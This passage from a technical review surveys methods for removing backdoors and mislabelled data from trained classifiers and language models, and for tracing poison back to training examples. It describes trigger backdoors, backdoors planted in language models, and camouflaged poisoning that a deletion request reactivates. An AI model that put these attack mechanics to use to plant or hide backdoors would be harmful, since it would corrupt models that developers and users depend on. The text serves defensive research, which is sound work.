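Other research makes the spread explanation plausible. Mozafari, Wani and colleagues (2025), in *Subtract the Corruption*, point out that a trigger is a consistent pattern, so a network can learn it as if it were a genuine feature and apply it to new pictures. Random wrong labels share no pattern, so the network can fit them only by memorising each picture, and earlier studies found that such memories are spread over neurons throughout the network. Triggers are therefore said to have high regularity and random labels low regularity. Swapped labels probably fall between the two, since the mislabelled pictures share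 a pair of classes but no visible mark.

### Potion

Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup (2024), who developed selective synaptic dampening, later tried to reduce the damage it causes. In *Potion*, they attribute much of this damage to errors in the importance estimates. When R is close to zero, a tiny error in it greatly changes the ratio F/R. Suppose F and R are both 0.01 for a weight, meaning that it is equally important to both sets and should not be dampened. If noise lowers the estimate of R to 0.0001, the ratio becomes 100 and the method wrongly shrinks the weight to a hundredth of its size.

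They replaced the average squared gradient with a measure that produces fewer extreme values. A classifier's output is a list of scores, one per class, and the length of that list, in the geometrical sense, is a single number. A related method had measured importance by how fast the square of this length changes when a weight changes. Potion uses the length itself. The difference follows from the chain rule:

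rate of change of length² = 2 × length × rate of change of length

Squaring the length of the output multiplies each importance by twice that length. If two outputs have lengths of 0.1 and 10, and both lengths change at a rate of 1, the squared version gives importances of 0.2 and 20, while Potion gives 1 for both.

Potion also chooses α in a new way. It starts with an α so high that almost nothing changes and lowers it step by step. After each step, the developer checks what share of the poisoned pictures in the forget set the model still gives the attacker's labels. The search stops when this share has fallen to a fifth of its original value.

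Reducing accuracy on the forget set to zero would harm the model. In CIFAR-10, about a tenth of the poisoned pictures already belonged to the attacker's class, so their labels are correct, and the model would have to become worse to get them wrong. Schoepf and colleagues think this explains some of the sharp drops in accuracy in the earlier benchmark, which chose settings partly by how many answers on the forget set changed. They also don't use accuracy on the retain set as a guide, because the undiscovered poisoned pictures there still have false labels, and a model that classified them correctly would appear to have become less accurate.

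The table gives averages over CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, three amounts of poison, and discovery rates from 10 to 100 per cent. "Poison healed" is the model's accuracy on pictures with the trigger, as a percentage of the accuracy of a model retrained without any poison. The last column shows the same measure when the developer has found only one poisoned picture.

| Method | Poison healed (%) | Change in utility (points) | Poison healed, one picture found (%) |
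|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 18.24 | 0 | 18.24 |
| Retraining from scratch | 40.68 | +0.04 | 19.49 |
| Selective synaptic dampening | 83.41 | −5.68 | 18.24 |
| Dampening with Potion's search | 87.52 | −3.76 | 18.24 |
| Potion | 93.72 | −1.41 | 68.01 |

Potion removed more of the poison than dampening did and caused a quarter of the damage. Its results varied less, with a standard deviation of 2 points compared with 14 for dampening. On CIFAR-10 it took about 11 seconds, while retraining took 141. It also removed most of a backdoor when given only a single example, although those results varied a good deal.

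The average for retraining somewhat overstates how well it works when only part of the poison has been found, because it includes the cases in which the developer had found all of it and retraining healed 99.99 per cent. Without those cases, the average would be about 34 per cent. When all the poison had been found, Potion healed only 94.5 per cent, so retraining is still the better choice for a developer who is sure the list is complete and can pay for the computation.

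Schoepf and colleagues also tried other triggers on a vision transformer, a more modern kind of network, without changing Potion's settings. On Imagenette, a set of photographs in ten classes, Potion healed 97.3 per cent of a patch backdoor and 80.8 per cent of one triggered by a faint wave pattern over the whole picture. The researchers suggest that the wave is harder to remove because it is more entangled with the picture. Retraining healed about 26 per cent of each backdoor. On ImageNet, with 1,000 classes, Potion healed 70.8 per cent of the patch backdoor and retraining 39.8 per cent.

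When the patch appeared in a random corner of each picture, the attack on Imagenette was weak. Repair healed 97.7 per cent, but the unrepaired model already scored 56.3 per cent on the same test. With only one poisoned picture to work from, no method could remove the moving patch.

The Potion paper leaves out swapped labels, on the view that the network has to memorise each wrongly labelled picture separately, so nothing links the pictures the developer has found to those still hidden. The figure of 93.72 per cent therefore covers only triggers. Potion's search also assumes that most of the attacker's labels are wrong. It would probably fail against the altered trucks in Pawelczyk and colleagues' targeted attack. Those trucks are correctly labelled, so a healed model should still classify them as trucks, and the search would never get its signal to stop.

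### Unlearning without a forget set

*Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (Newatia, Nguyen and colleagues, April 2026) reported some success on both faults. Its method, RELOAD, was first designed to address a privacy problem. Most unlearning methods need the forget set, so a company has to keep the records that people have asked it to delete until it carries out the unlearning. With RELOAD, the company can delete them at once if it saved the total gradient over all the data when training ended.

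Gradients add up, so subtracting the gradient on the retain set from the saved total gives the gradient on the missing records. If the total for some weight is 0.5 and the retain set accounts for 0.45, the forget set must account for 0.05. RELOAD takes one step of gradient ascent with this difference, and then computes a "knowledge value" for each weight:

knowledge value = (|total gradient − retain gradient| + ε) / (|total gradient| + ε)

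where ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. In the example the knowledge value is about 0.1. RELOAD resets the weights with the lowest values, for instance to new random numbers, and then trains the network on the retain set.

This method uses almost the opposite principle from dampening, which selects weights to which the loss on the forget set is highly sensitive. Newatia and colleagues argue that weights with a small gradient on the forget set should be reset, because the small gradient means that training has already adjusted them to fit those examples.

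In most of their tests on the Goel benchmark, including those with swapped labels, RELOAD had the highest corrected accuracy when little of the bad data had been found, even when only 10 per cent had. The exception was the backdoor on CIFAR-100, where the bad teacher method did better, although Goel and colleagues had found that it performed poorly. RELOAD used between 14 and 40 per cent of the computation needed for retraining.

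The losses of utility, which are in an appendix, were large. The ranges below cover three amounts of bad data.

| Fault | Change in utility, CIFAR-10 (points) | Change in utility, CIFAR-100 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | −7.6 to −8.1 | −13.2 to −13.6 |
| Swapped labels | −0.2 to −2.2 | −4.5 to −5.2 |

For a backdoor, this is much worse than Potion's average loss of 1.4 points. A loss of one or two points on CIFAR-10 seems acceptable for swapped labels, on which dampening had failed and Potion was not tested. But the results may not be stable. In a separate comparison of RELOAD's variants, the standard version lost 26 points on swapped labels in CIFAR-100, with a standard deviation of 30. The researchers also tried correcting the pictures they had found and putting them back into the retain set. This should have made the task easier, but on the CIFAR-100 backdoor it cut accuracy by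 73 points, leaving the classifier useless.

RELOAD's last step trains the network on a retain set that still contains most of the poison, so it is also puzzling that the backdoor does not return. One possible reason is that this step uses a much lower learning rate than the original training did (0.004 against 0.025 on CIFAR-10), so the network may never fully relearn the trigger.

RELOAD reset about 40 per cent of the weights to remove the CIFAR-10 backdoor and about 20 per cent to repair the swapped labels, so its success does not depend on finding a few responsible weights. So broad a reset could well remove a backdoor stored in a few weights, along with much that was useful, which may be why the backdoor repairs reduced accuracy so much. The repair of the swapped labels is compatible with an effect spread across many weights, but resetting a fifth of a network is weak evidence of where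 in that fifth the effect was.

### When the training data is gone

A developer who has adapted somebody else's model may have no training data and so be unable to build even a partial forget set. CUTS, a method designed by Mozafari and colleagues for this case, needs only the model and knowledge of the type of corruption, perhaps from an incident report. The developer collects a small number of similar pictures and corrupts them in the same way, for example by adding the white patch and the attacker's label. The developer then trains the model briefly on these pictures to get a task vector and subtracts a multiple of it, as Dige and colleagues did with stereotypes.

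This works for a trigger because a network that has learned the trigger responds to it on any picture, even one it has never seen. It is less obvious why new examples should help with random wrong labels, since the model never memorised those examples. The researchers argue that training on any wrong labels moves the weights in roughly the same direction, whichever pictures carry them. They report that CUTS nearly eliminated backdoors with little loss of accuracy and recovered much of the accuracy lost to wrong labels.

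For a backdoor, the developer increases the multiple until the trigger produces the attacker's answer on no more than 1 per cent of the new pictures. The discovery rate no longer matters, but the developer has to know what the trigger looks like. This stopping rule also measures only how often the model gives the attacker's answer, so the developer would need a separate test of whether it now gives the right one.

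## Moving corrupted data into parameters that can be discarded

A developer who finds bad examples in the training data may not know what kind of fault those examples have caused, and each repair described so far suits only some faults. In *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)*, Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues (2025) tried to design a repair that works on all of these faults. REM adds new neurons to a trained image classifier, steers the effect of the bad data into those neurons, and then deletes them. Schoepf also led the work on Potion, which removes backdoors by shrinking selected weights.

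### A map of faults

Schoepf and colleagues place faults along two axes, discovery rate and regularity. To measure regularity, they suggest training many models without a given bad example and recording how often those models still give it the bad label. A picture with a trigger would score close to 1, because the models would learn the same rule from the other poisoned pictures. A picture of a frog randomly labelled "ship" would score close to 0, because nothing else in the data supports that label.

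They tested random wrong labels (low regularity), labels swapped between two classes (medium) and a trigger (high), each at ten discovery rates from 10 to 100 per cent.

Retraining from scratch, further training and SCRUB all train on the undiscovered bad examples, which do more harm when they share a pattern. A model can learn a rule from fifty pictures with a trigger and apply it to every new picture with that trigger, but it learns little more from fifty random wrong labels than those fifty wrong answers. Retraining therefore fails more suddenly on triggers than on random labels as the discovery rate falls.

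Potion has the opposite weakness. It usually needs to shrink only a few weights to remove a trigger, but with random wrong labels it keeps searching until it has badly damaged the network. Schoepf and colleagues attribute this to the scattered traces that such labels leave. They suspect that gradient ascent does worse on less regular faults for the same reason.

They did not measure where the traces lie, but an earlier study, *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (Maini, Mozer and colleagues, 2023), gives their explanation some support. It gave a tenth of the pictures in CIFAR-10 random wrong labels and trained a network on them. The researchers then took 1,000 mislabelled and 1,000 clean pictures and, for each one, switched off the most important neurons one at a time until the network's prediction changed. This took 5.1 neurons on average for a mislabelled picture and 15.7 for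 a clean one, and the neurons were scattered over many layers.

A single wrong label thus seems to depend on very few neurons, but 1,000 unrelated wrong labels can depend on many different small groups of neurons, and switching them all off could ruin the network. The test also measures only how few neurons must be switched off to change an answer, so other neurons may hold part of the memory.

### How REM works

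REM starts by adding randomly initialised neurons to the trained network. (In a convolutional network such as ResNet-9, these are extra channels in each layer.)

It then trains the old neurons alone, using a version of negative preference optimisation, to stop giving the bad labels to the forget set. Training stops when they give the bad labels to fewer than 20 per cent of the set. This step does not use the retain set, so undiscovered poison in that set cannot bring the fault back, but the network loses accuracy on ordinary pictures.

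The next step repairs that damage by training the enlarged network on the whole training set, including the known bad examples with their bad labels. Every example passes through all the old neurons but only a fifth of the new ones. A fixed list, called a mask, determines which. Each example in the retain set gets its own random mask, while all the known bad examples share one. Training minimises, apart from a constant factor,

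log(1 + a) − log(1 + b)

averaged over the examples. Here a is the enlarged network's loss on a training example, divided by its loss when the repair began. The ratio b is the same for the old neurons alone on a known bad example. Making a small restores accuracy, and making b large keeps the bad labels out of the old neurons. The logarithm limits the damage, because the pressure to raise b is proportional to 1/(1 + b), which falls from a half at b = 1 to a tenth at b = 9.

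Training on known bad examples again lets the new neurons in the shared mask absorb the examples' effect. This training discourages the old neurons from producing the bad labels, so the new neurons learn to produce them.

REM repeats the removal and repair steps for up to ten passes through the data, then deletes all the new neurons, which returns the network to its original size.

### Why undiscovered examples follow the known ones

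An undiscovered poisoned picture has its own random mask, but it overlaps with the shared mask. If there are 100 new neurons and each mask contains 20, the two masks have four neurons in common on average, and those four have already learned to respond to the trigger.

If the score for the attacker's class must rise by 5 points on this picture and the four neurons supply 2 of them, the remaining error is 3 instead of 5. With a squared-error loss, the gradient that would train the old neurons to respond to the trigger is then 40 per cent smaller. Training the old neurons not to respond to the trigger in known examples also makes them respond less to it in undiscovered ones, because the trigger is the same.

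Schoepf and colleagues checked this on a backdoor attack in which half the poisoned pictures had been identified. At the start, the old neurons assigned the attacker's label to 99.0 per cent of the poisoned pictures. After five passes, the figure was about 10 per cent, the rate expected from guessing among ten classes. With the relevant new neurons switched on, the network still assigned the attacker's label.

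Randomly mislabelled pictures share no trigger, and the old neurons may have memorised the undiscovered ones during the original training. Yet with half of the mislabelled pictures known, REM correctly classified 75 to 77 per cent of them all. Even if it corrected every known one, the network must also have correctly classified about half of the undiscovered ones. It had probably never memorised some of those.

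### Results on images

The main experiments used CIFAR-10 with 1,000 corrupted pictures. Healing here is the repaired model's accuracy on those pictures. The combined score is healing times utility, calculated for each run and then averaged over all three faults and ten discovery rates. The last column gives the combined score for a small vision transformer trained on pictures of house numbers.

| Method | Healing (%) | Utility (%) | Combined score | Combined score, transformer |
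|---|---|---|---|---|
| REM | 81.2 | 90.5 | 73.4 | 73.3 |
| Negative preference optimisation | 64.8 | 87.6 | 56.4 | 65.6 |
| Gradient ascent | 64.0 | 87.0 | 55.5 | 67.1 |
| Retraining from scratch | 53.6 | 90.5 | 48.5 | 56.4 |
| SCRUB | 47.1 | 90.7 | 42.7 | 55.3 |
| Bad teacher | 46.2 | 90.2 | 41.6 | 52.4 |
| Potion | 49.4 | 53.1 | 36.2 | out of memory |
| No unlearning | 35.3 | 89.9 | 31.7 | 51.0 |

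REM performed best on both networks with the same settings throughout, which matters to a developer who cannot tell which fault their data has. REM took 10.7 per cent of the original training time, about the same as Potion. Gradient ascent, which the earlier benchmark by Goel and colleagues left out, outperformed retraining.

Potion tends to succeed at both healing and utility or fail at both, so its average combines two very different results. If healing and utility varied independently, the combined score would be about 26 (100 × 0.494 × 0.531), but it was 36. This table is not a good reason to reject Potion when a developer is sure that the fault is a trigger.

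The first three columns come from a network with half the usual capacity, which memorises fewer wrong labels. At full capacity, REM scored 59.7, retraining 40.4 and the unrepaired network 13.8. The ranking is similar to that at half capacity, but REM leaves much more of the fault in place. On Imagenette, with only 100 corrupted pictures, REM scored 61.0, SCRUB 54.5 and retraining 51.5.

To see which parts of REM mattered, the researchers removed them one at a time. Without the continued pressure on the old neurons during the repair, the combined score fell from 73.4 to 71.4. Replacing the redirection with ordinary training on the retain set lowered it to 69.8. They call redirection essential, but replacing it removes only 3.6 points of REM's 17-point lead over negative preference optimisation alone. Most of that lead seems to come from repairing the network while continuing to push the known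 bad labels out. Redirection may matter more for triggers at low discovery rates, where training on the retain set is most dangerous, but an average over thirty cases cannot show that.

REM needs the whole training set, unlike CUTS, the method of Mozafari and colleagues. Its masks are also crude. Each new neuron is either on or off for a given example, and the masks of undiscovered bad examples overlap with the shared mask only by chance. Schoepf and colleagues suggest softer masks that could adjust during training, so that similar bad examples use the same neurons. REM did slightly better in a test where they gave the shared mask to every corrupted picture, including those a developer would not have found.

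All the experiments used small image classifiers. The researchers expect REM to carry over to language models, because they placed the new neurons in a part of the transformer that language models also have, but they did not test this. No independent replication seems to exist yet. The closest evidence from language models comes from methods that set aside the removable neurons before training.

### Example-tied dropout

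Maini and colleagues introduced example-tied dropout, the method that inspired REM's masks. Like SISA, it prepares for removal in advance, but it divides the neurons of one network rather than splitting the data among separate models. Some neurons are active for every example. Each example also has a small fixed set of memorisation neurons that are active only when the network trains on that example. After training, the developer switches off all the memorisation neurons.

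A feature that helps with many pictures, such as the shape of a ship, receives consistent updates in the shared neurons. Other pictures don't reinforce a random wrong label there, so the network stores it more easily in that picture's own neurons, and the developer doesn't need to find any of the bad examples.

When a tenth of the labels in CIFAR-10 were wrong, switching off the memorisation neurons reduced the share of wrong labels that the network reproduced from 99.3 to 3.1 per cent. Accuracy rose from 79.3 to 82.7 per cent on new pictures but fell from 99.9 to 90.8 per cent on correctly labelled training pictures. Most of the clean pictures that the network no longer recognised were ambiguous or unusual, and some were in fact mislabelled. The method cannot distinguish a rare but correct example from a mistake, which could be a serious problem if the rare examples come from patients with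 an uncommon disease.

In Schoepf and colleagues' tests, example-tied dropout alone had a combined score of 50.1, slightly above retraining. It lowered utility by about two percentage points compared with ordinary training. It did not protect against triggers, because a trigger is a pattern shared by many pictures and the shared neurons learn it like any other shared pattern. Using REM on a network trained this way improved healing from 81.2 to 83.3 per cent but lowered utility from 90.5 to 88.0, so the combined score hardly changed.

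*Memorization Sinks* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2025) adapted the idea to language models of 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, targeting passages that a model memorises because they recur in its training data. Each passage has an identifier that determines which of the reserved memorisation neurons it uses, so every repetition activates the same ones. In ordinary training, a model partly learns a repeated passage, forgets some of it while training on other text, and learns it again, which spreads the memory through the network. The memorisation neurons receive fewer interfering updates and retain what they have learned, so the shared neurons are less likely to relearn it.

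Switching off the reserved neurons closed at least half of the gap between the model's loss on the repeated passages and its loss on new text. Performance on new text stayed close to that of an ordinarily trained model. In smaller tests, the method tolerated errors in 10 per cent of the identifiers for repeated passages but worked much less well when half were wrong. Web datasets contain many near-copies of the same text, so assigning consistent identifiers could be difficult.

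### Routing gradients in language models

Gradient routing (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) gives the developer more direct control over where a model stores what it learns. The method multiplies gradients by a mask that depends on the training example. A mask value of 1 lets an update through, and 0 blocks it. The developer can label some text as unwanted, make it update mainly a reserved group of neurons, and delete those neurons after training.

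In one experiment, researchers trained a 28-million-parameter model on children's stories and tried to remove its ability to predict stories that mentioned forests or trees, which made up a fifth of the data. When only some of the unwanted stories were labelled, gradient routing removed more of the ability than filtering, which trains a new model without the labelled stories. When all of them were labelled, filtering made the ability harder to relearn. Gradient routing also reduced performance on the other stories, and this reduction grew with the amount of text routed.

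Cloud and colleagues attribute the advantage with incomplete labels to what they call absorption. It resembles the way REM moves undiscovered poison along with known poison. Once the reserved neurons help predict labelled forest stories, they also help predict unlabelled ones, which reduces the error that would otherwise cause the rest of the network to learn the same material. In another model, the researchers routed only the word "California" to one reserved position in the network's internal state. The words most closely associated with that position came to include "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", although the researchers had not routed them.

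Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, measured how much unlabelled material leaks into the parameters that are kept. They trained a 64-million-parameter model on stories in English and Spanish, aiming to remove the Spanish. In one test they left a fifth of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved parameters, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7 per cent of the unlabelled amount. Among models of 8 to 64 million parameters, the larger ones leaked less. The researchers also examined the gradients and found that Spanish text mainly updated the reserved parameters even without masking.

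The researchers then removed biology knowledge from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. The model needed 350 steps of further training to recover that knowledge, as many as a model trained on strictly filtered data, while a conventionally unlearned model needed only 50. Their method slowed the learning of everything else by about 5 or 6 per cent.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test so far, using models of up to 5 billion parameters. Each had removable modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp. After removing a module, the researchers measured what the model retained as the fraction of an ordinary model's training needed to reach the same loss on that subject. In a test on smaller models with only half the training data labelled, the figure was 0.60 for their method and 0.85 for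 filtering. Much of any model's success at predicting the text of a virology paper comes from its general command of English, so a figure of 0.60 does not necessarily mean the removal was poor.

Ghosal and colleagues found two problems with strict gradient masking, in which repeated passages can update only the reserved neurons. The model learned general language more slowly, and deleting the reserved neurons after training made the model worse because the other neurons had adapted to them. Later designs reduce both problems. Shilov and colleagues switch the reserved parameters off while training on text they are confident is harmless, so the rest of the network learns to work without them. Roland and colleagues let text on a restricted subject update the shared parameters some of the time, and usually leave the modules off for general text.

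### Planning for an unknown fault

These language-model experiments removed subjects that the researchers had chosen in advance. A developer can reasonably decide before training that they may need to remove a model's knowledge of virology later. Reserving neurons for a backdoor whose trigger nobody has seen, or for a supplier's data that nobody yet suspects, is much harder. With example-tied dropout, developers don't have to identify the data in advance, but the method fails on backdoor triggers.

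Schoepf and colleagues combined the two ideas by giving all the poisoned pictures a shared mask from the start of training. This captured the trigger well, but it required knowing which pictures were poisoned, and a developer who knew that would leave them out. They suggest a variation for a developer who has found only some of the poisoned pictures before training. The developer would keep those pictures in the training data with a shared mask, rather than delete them, in the hope that similar undiscovered examples would end up in the same neurons.

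## Choosing what to delete: tracing poison to its source, and deletion requests made in bad faith

Most of the repairs described so far start from a forget set, which the researchers could supply because they had planted the bad data themselves. A developer usually starts with a symptom, such as a camera system misreading a stop sign as a speed limit sign, and has to work out which of 50,000 or 50 million training examples caused the mistake. Other forget sets come from users' deletion requests, and some of those users may mean harm.

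### Delta-Influence

Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Δ-Influence*, trace poison from as little as one wrong prediction. Influence functions estimate how much each training example contributed to the prediction, but on deep networks the obvious approach of deleting the highest-scoring examples flags far too many. In one of their tests, that approach flagged about 17,000 of 50,000 training pictures to catch 500 poisoned ones.

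Delta-Influence looks at how the scores change when the developer alters the test picture:

1. Estimate every training example's influence on the wrong prediction.
2. Alter the test picture in an ordinary way, such as blurring or rotating it, pair it with a random label, and estimate the influences again. Repeat this with several alterations.
3. Flag each training example whose score falls sharply in all or nearly all of the repeats.
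4. Hand the flagged examples to an unlearning method.

In the invented example below, a classifier has misclassified a car as a truck. A high score means a training example made this error more likely. The developer flags an example if its score falls by more than 5 in at least three of the four repeats.

| Training example | Original score | Blurred, "frog" | Rotated, "ship" | Recoloured, "deer" | Flipped, "cat" | Large falls |
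|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned picture A | 40 | 6 | 2 | 9 | 4 | 4 |
| Poisoned picture B | 12 | 1 | 3 | 8 | −2 | 3 |
| Clean truck A | 20 | 9 | 16 | 8 | 11 | 3 |
| Clean truck B | 15 | 13 | 18 | 2 | 16 | 1 |

Deleting everything with an original score above 14 would remove both clean trucks but leave poisoned picture B. Delta-Influence flags both poisoned pictures, but it also wrongly flags one of the two clean trucks.

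The model learned from the poisoned pictures to connect a hidden pattern with "truck", so these pictures don't support "frog" or "ship", and their scores collapse. The scores of most clean pictures fluctuate with no clear trend. Changing only the label caught nearly all the poison in most tests but flagged too many clean pictures. Changing only the picture usually missed much more of the poison.

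### How well it found the poison

The researchers tried three attacks on a ResNet-18 image classifier. The first put a patch in the corner of each poisoned picture, and the second put a faint pattern over the whole picture. Both also changed the labels. The third, Witches' Brew, subtly altered the pictures but kept their correct labels, and Pawelczyk and colleagues had found it very hard to remove. The researchers poisoned 500 pictures in CIFAR-10 and 125 in CIFAR-100 (350 for the patch).

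Delta-Influence was compared with five other detectors. Activation clustering and spectral signatures look for unusual groups or outliers in the network's internal activity. Frequency detection uses a separate classifier trained to spot backdoor-like patterns in an image's frequencies. EK-FAC and TRAK are influence methods, applied with a simple cut-off. Delta-Influence takes its scores from EK-FAC.

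The table gives two percentages for each attack on CIFAR-10: the share of poisoned pictures that the detector found, and the share of flagged pictures that were poisoned. Flagging pictures at random would give a second figure of 1 per cent.

| Detector | Faint pattern | Witches' Brew | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 88.3 / 1.3 | 96.8 / 1.4 | 88.3 / 3.6 |
| Activation clustering | 99.1 / 2.2 | 93.4 / 2.1 | 94.9 / 2.2 |
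| Frequency detection | 3.2 / 0.4 | 93.6 / 10.2 | 72.3 / 8.0 |
| TRAK | 70.6 / 1.4 | 49.8 / 1.0 | 93.6 / 1.9 |
| EK-FAC | 100 / 2.9 | 17.4 / 0.8 | 67.1 / 2.8 |
| Delta-Influence | 100 / 13.3 | 19.4 / 3.3 | 99.1 / 17.6 |

Finding 96.8 per cent of the poison at 1.4 per cent precision means flagging about 35,000 pictures, or 70 per cent of the dataset. For the faint pattern, Delta-Influence flagged about 3,800 pictures, of which about 3,300 were clean. Li and colleagues say that Delta-Influence had the highest precision throughout, but in their results frequency detection was more precise on Witches' Brew in CIFAR-10.

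They also say that the method needs no prior knowledge of the attack. This is true of the alterations, which are standard, but they chose the thresholds for all the detectors through a search based on detection accuracy and false alarms. A developer without known examples of poison could not run that search.

### How well the poison was removed

When models were retrained without the pictures that Delta-Influence flagged, the attack succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time in all six combinations of attack and CIFAR dataset. The next best detectors, activation clustering and EK-FAC, achieved this in three of the six.

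In a test of the Witches' Brew poisoning attack on CIFAR-10, removing the flagged pictures stopped the attack completely, even though they included only 19.4 per cent of the poison. Removing the other 80.6 per cent instead left the attack fully effective. The researchers conclude that the attack depends on only a few of the poisoned pictures.

This is probably right, but the comparison is not quite even, because the flagged set also contained over 2,800 clean pictures, some of which may have helped the attack, while the other set contained only poison. The word "completely" is also based on very few predictions, since Witches' Brew targets one picture at a time and the results average three runs.

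The starting point of the trace also matters. When the researchers traced influence on a known poisoned training picture, rather than on the wrong prediction, they found 8.4 per cent of the CIFAR-10 poison and the attack still worked every time, but the same approach succeeded on CIFAR-100.

They then gave the Delta-Influence list to five unlearning methods. Retraining from scratch and further training on the retain set removed the poison and preserved accuracy. On Imagenette, further training was noticeably more accurate than retraining. SCRUB and selective synaptic dampening removed the poison but lost a lot of accuracy, and the bad teacher method failed to remove it.

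The false alarms explain much of this. When most of the listed pictures are clean, SCRUB pushes the model away from thousands of correct answers, and dampening shrinks weights the model uses to classify those pictures. Retraining and further training only leave those pictures out. With the less precise lists from four of the other detectors, SCRUB either left a model no better than an untrained one or failed to remove the poison.

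The success of further training is harder to explain, because in Pawelczyk and colleagues' tests it usually failed against targeted poison, even with a complete list of the poisoned examples. Differences in the training budget or the strength of the attack may explain the conflicting results.

### The cost of a wrong list

If a backdoor uses the faint pattern, a developer who misses even a small part of the poison may leave it working. When the list of poisoned data was incomplete, the backdoor that used the patch was easier to remove than the one that used the faint pattern.

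Deleting clean data also lowers accuracy. On Imagenette, EK-FAC found 99.1 per cent of the patch poison and Delta-Influence found 100 per cent. But EK-FAC also flagged about 3,000 clean pictures, compared with about 900 for Delta-Influence, and accuracy after retraining was 68.7 per cent with EK-FAC and 79.7 per cent with Delta-Influence. Starting from five wrong predictions instead of one raised Delta-Influence's precision from 49.0 to 66.7 per cent, and ten raised it little further.

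A developer can therefore tolerate many false alarms if clean data is plentiful and retraining is affordable. Treating a flag as evidence against whoever supplied the picture would be much less reasonable, because for the faint pattern on CIFAR-10, 87 of every 100 flagged pictures were not poisoned.

### Tracing in language models

Influence methods compare gradients, and a gradient has one number for every weight. For a model with 70 billion weights, storing one example's gradient at two bytes per number takes 140 gigabytes, so storing the gradients for 3.8 million examples would take over 500,000 terabytes.

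Li, Le and colleagues (2026), in *LoRIF*, nevertheless estimated influences for a model and dataset of that size. Their method compresses each layer's gradient into a much smaller table of numbers, then stores two short lists whose products approximate the table. For a 32 by 32 table, it stores 64 numbers instead of 1,024. Compared with an earlier method, it needed up to 20 times less storage and answered queries up to 20 times faster, with similar or better accuracy.

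A simpler version is fast enough to screen a whole fine-tuning dataset. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) dropped the curvature term and used only the last four blocks of the network. They processed 939,343 examples in about an hour on eight high-end graphics processors. They then removed the fifth of the dataset whose gradients best matched those of unsafe answers, and trained models on the rest. An automated attack on the models' safeguards succeeded up to 22 per cent less often, and the models largely kept their abilities. Much of the removed data looked harmless, including arithmetic word problems and records of software tools failing.

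The link between a particular example and a particular behaviour is less certain. Reddy and colleagues also studied two models that had become broadly harmful after fine-tuning on insecure code. They checked how often an insecure example's gradient matched the harmful answers better than a secure example's did. Guessing would give 50 per cent, and the result was 86.5 per cent for a Mistral model but only 60.4 per cent for a Qwen model. A forget set chosen using the Qwen scores would contain a lot of secure code.

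Comparing gradients has sometimes failed to trace backdoors to the poisoned examples. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports tests on models of seven and eight billion parameters, with backdoors planted by fine-tuning. On Llama 2, the top 100 examples chosen by conventional methods included only four to nine poisoned ones, close to what a random pick would give. Li, Zhao and colleagues attribute this to each example's effect being spread over billions of weights, which leaves more noise than signal.

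Their own method, RepT, uses the model's internal state at one layer instead of its weights. It records that state at the end of the prompt, along with the direction in which the state would have to change to produce the first word of the answer. It then ranks training examples by how similar their records are to that of the bad output, and nearly all of the top 100 were poisoned. But examples with the same trigger are naturally alike, so this result may be better evidence that RepT finds a shared pattern than that it measures what caused the behaviour.

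Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested the causal question more directly. They trained small language models with and without the sentences that contained a particular fact or illustrated a particular grammatical rule, and kept the cases where only the model trained with those sentences had learned it. They then checked whether influence functions identified the removed sentences.

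On average they did, but the individual lists were unreliable. For one rule of grammar, up to 86 per cent of the ten highest-ranked sentences were of the right kind. For another, which governs words like "himself", the best result was 30 per cent, while a plain keyword search scored 100. For facts, the best result was 35 per cent. For the fact that Paris is the capital of France, the method tended to return sentences that mentioned only Paris or only France. Deleting the ten highest-ranked sentences for a false claim would therefore often leave its real sources in place. The models were small and each result came from a single training run, so the figures may not hold for larger models.

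Some researchers use influence only to draw up a shortlist. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026), which studies models that summarise text, shortlists the most influential 20 per cent of examples, filters them by meaning and unlearns those that remain by gradient ascent. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026) avoids gradients and traces malicious code suggestions by matching features of their behaviour to the fine-tuning data.

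All these rankings score each example separately, but an example's effect can depend on the rest of the data. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a model to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, and a second model trained on them alone never answered in German. When the training data also included 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users, the second model answered Michael in German 72 per cent of the time and everyone else in English.

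The model apparently learned from the ordinary lists that German was unrelated to number lists, which left the name as the explanation. A developer who tested only the 5,000 suspicious examples would have concluded that they were harmless.

### Deletion that releases hidden poison

An attacker can exploit this dependence between examples. *Hidden Poison* (Di, Douglas and colleagues, 2023) introduced camouflaged poisoning, in which the attacker contributes two groups of training examples. One group, the poison, pushes the model towards a wrong answer on one chosen picture, and the other, the camouflage, counteracts that push. If the poison adds 5 points to the wrong class's score and the camouflage takes 5 away, the trained model behaves normally. The attacker then asks the developer to delete the camouflage, which restores the 5 points to the wrong class's score.

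Retraining from scratch does not help, because the poison is still in the retain set. The attack works because the developer carries out the deletion properly. Any approximate method that closely matches retraining should therefore be vulnerable too. The researchers confirmed this for one such method, which logs training updates and later reverses them.

Di and colleagues ran their main experiments on CIFAR-10, with the poison and the camouflage each equal to 0.6 per cent of the clean data. When the poison worked, the camouflage hid it at least 70 per cent of the time in four kinds of network and about 30 per cent of the time in two others. On Imagenette, the poison worked in only 25 to 40 per cent of attempts. They warn against taking comfort from such figures, since an attacker can test attempts privately and use only one that succeeds.

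The attacker needs to know a good deal, including something close to the training data, though the attack often worked on a different network from the one used to prepare it. Both groups of pictures have correct labels and look ordinary to a person. They also resemble each other in the network's internal features, so the researchers expect filters based on those features to miss them. Defences against the underlying poisoning method would probably work better.

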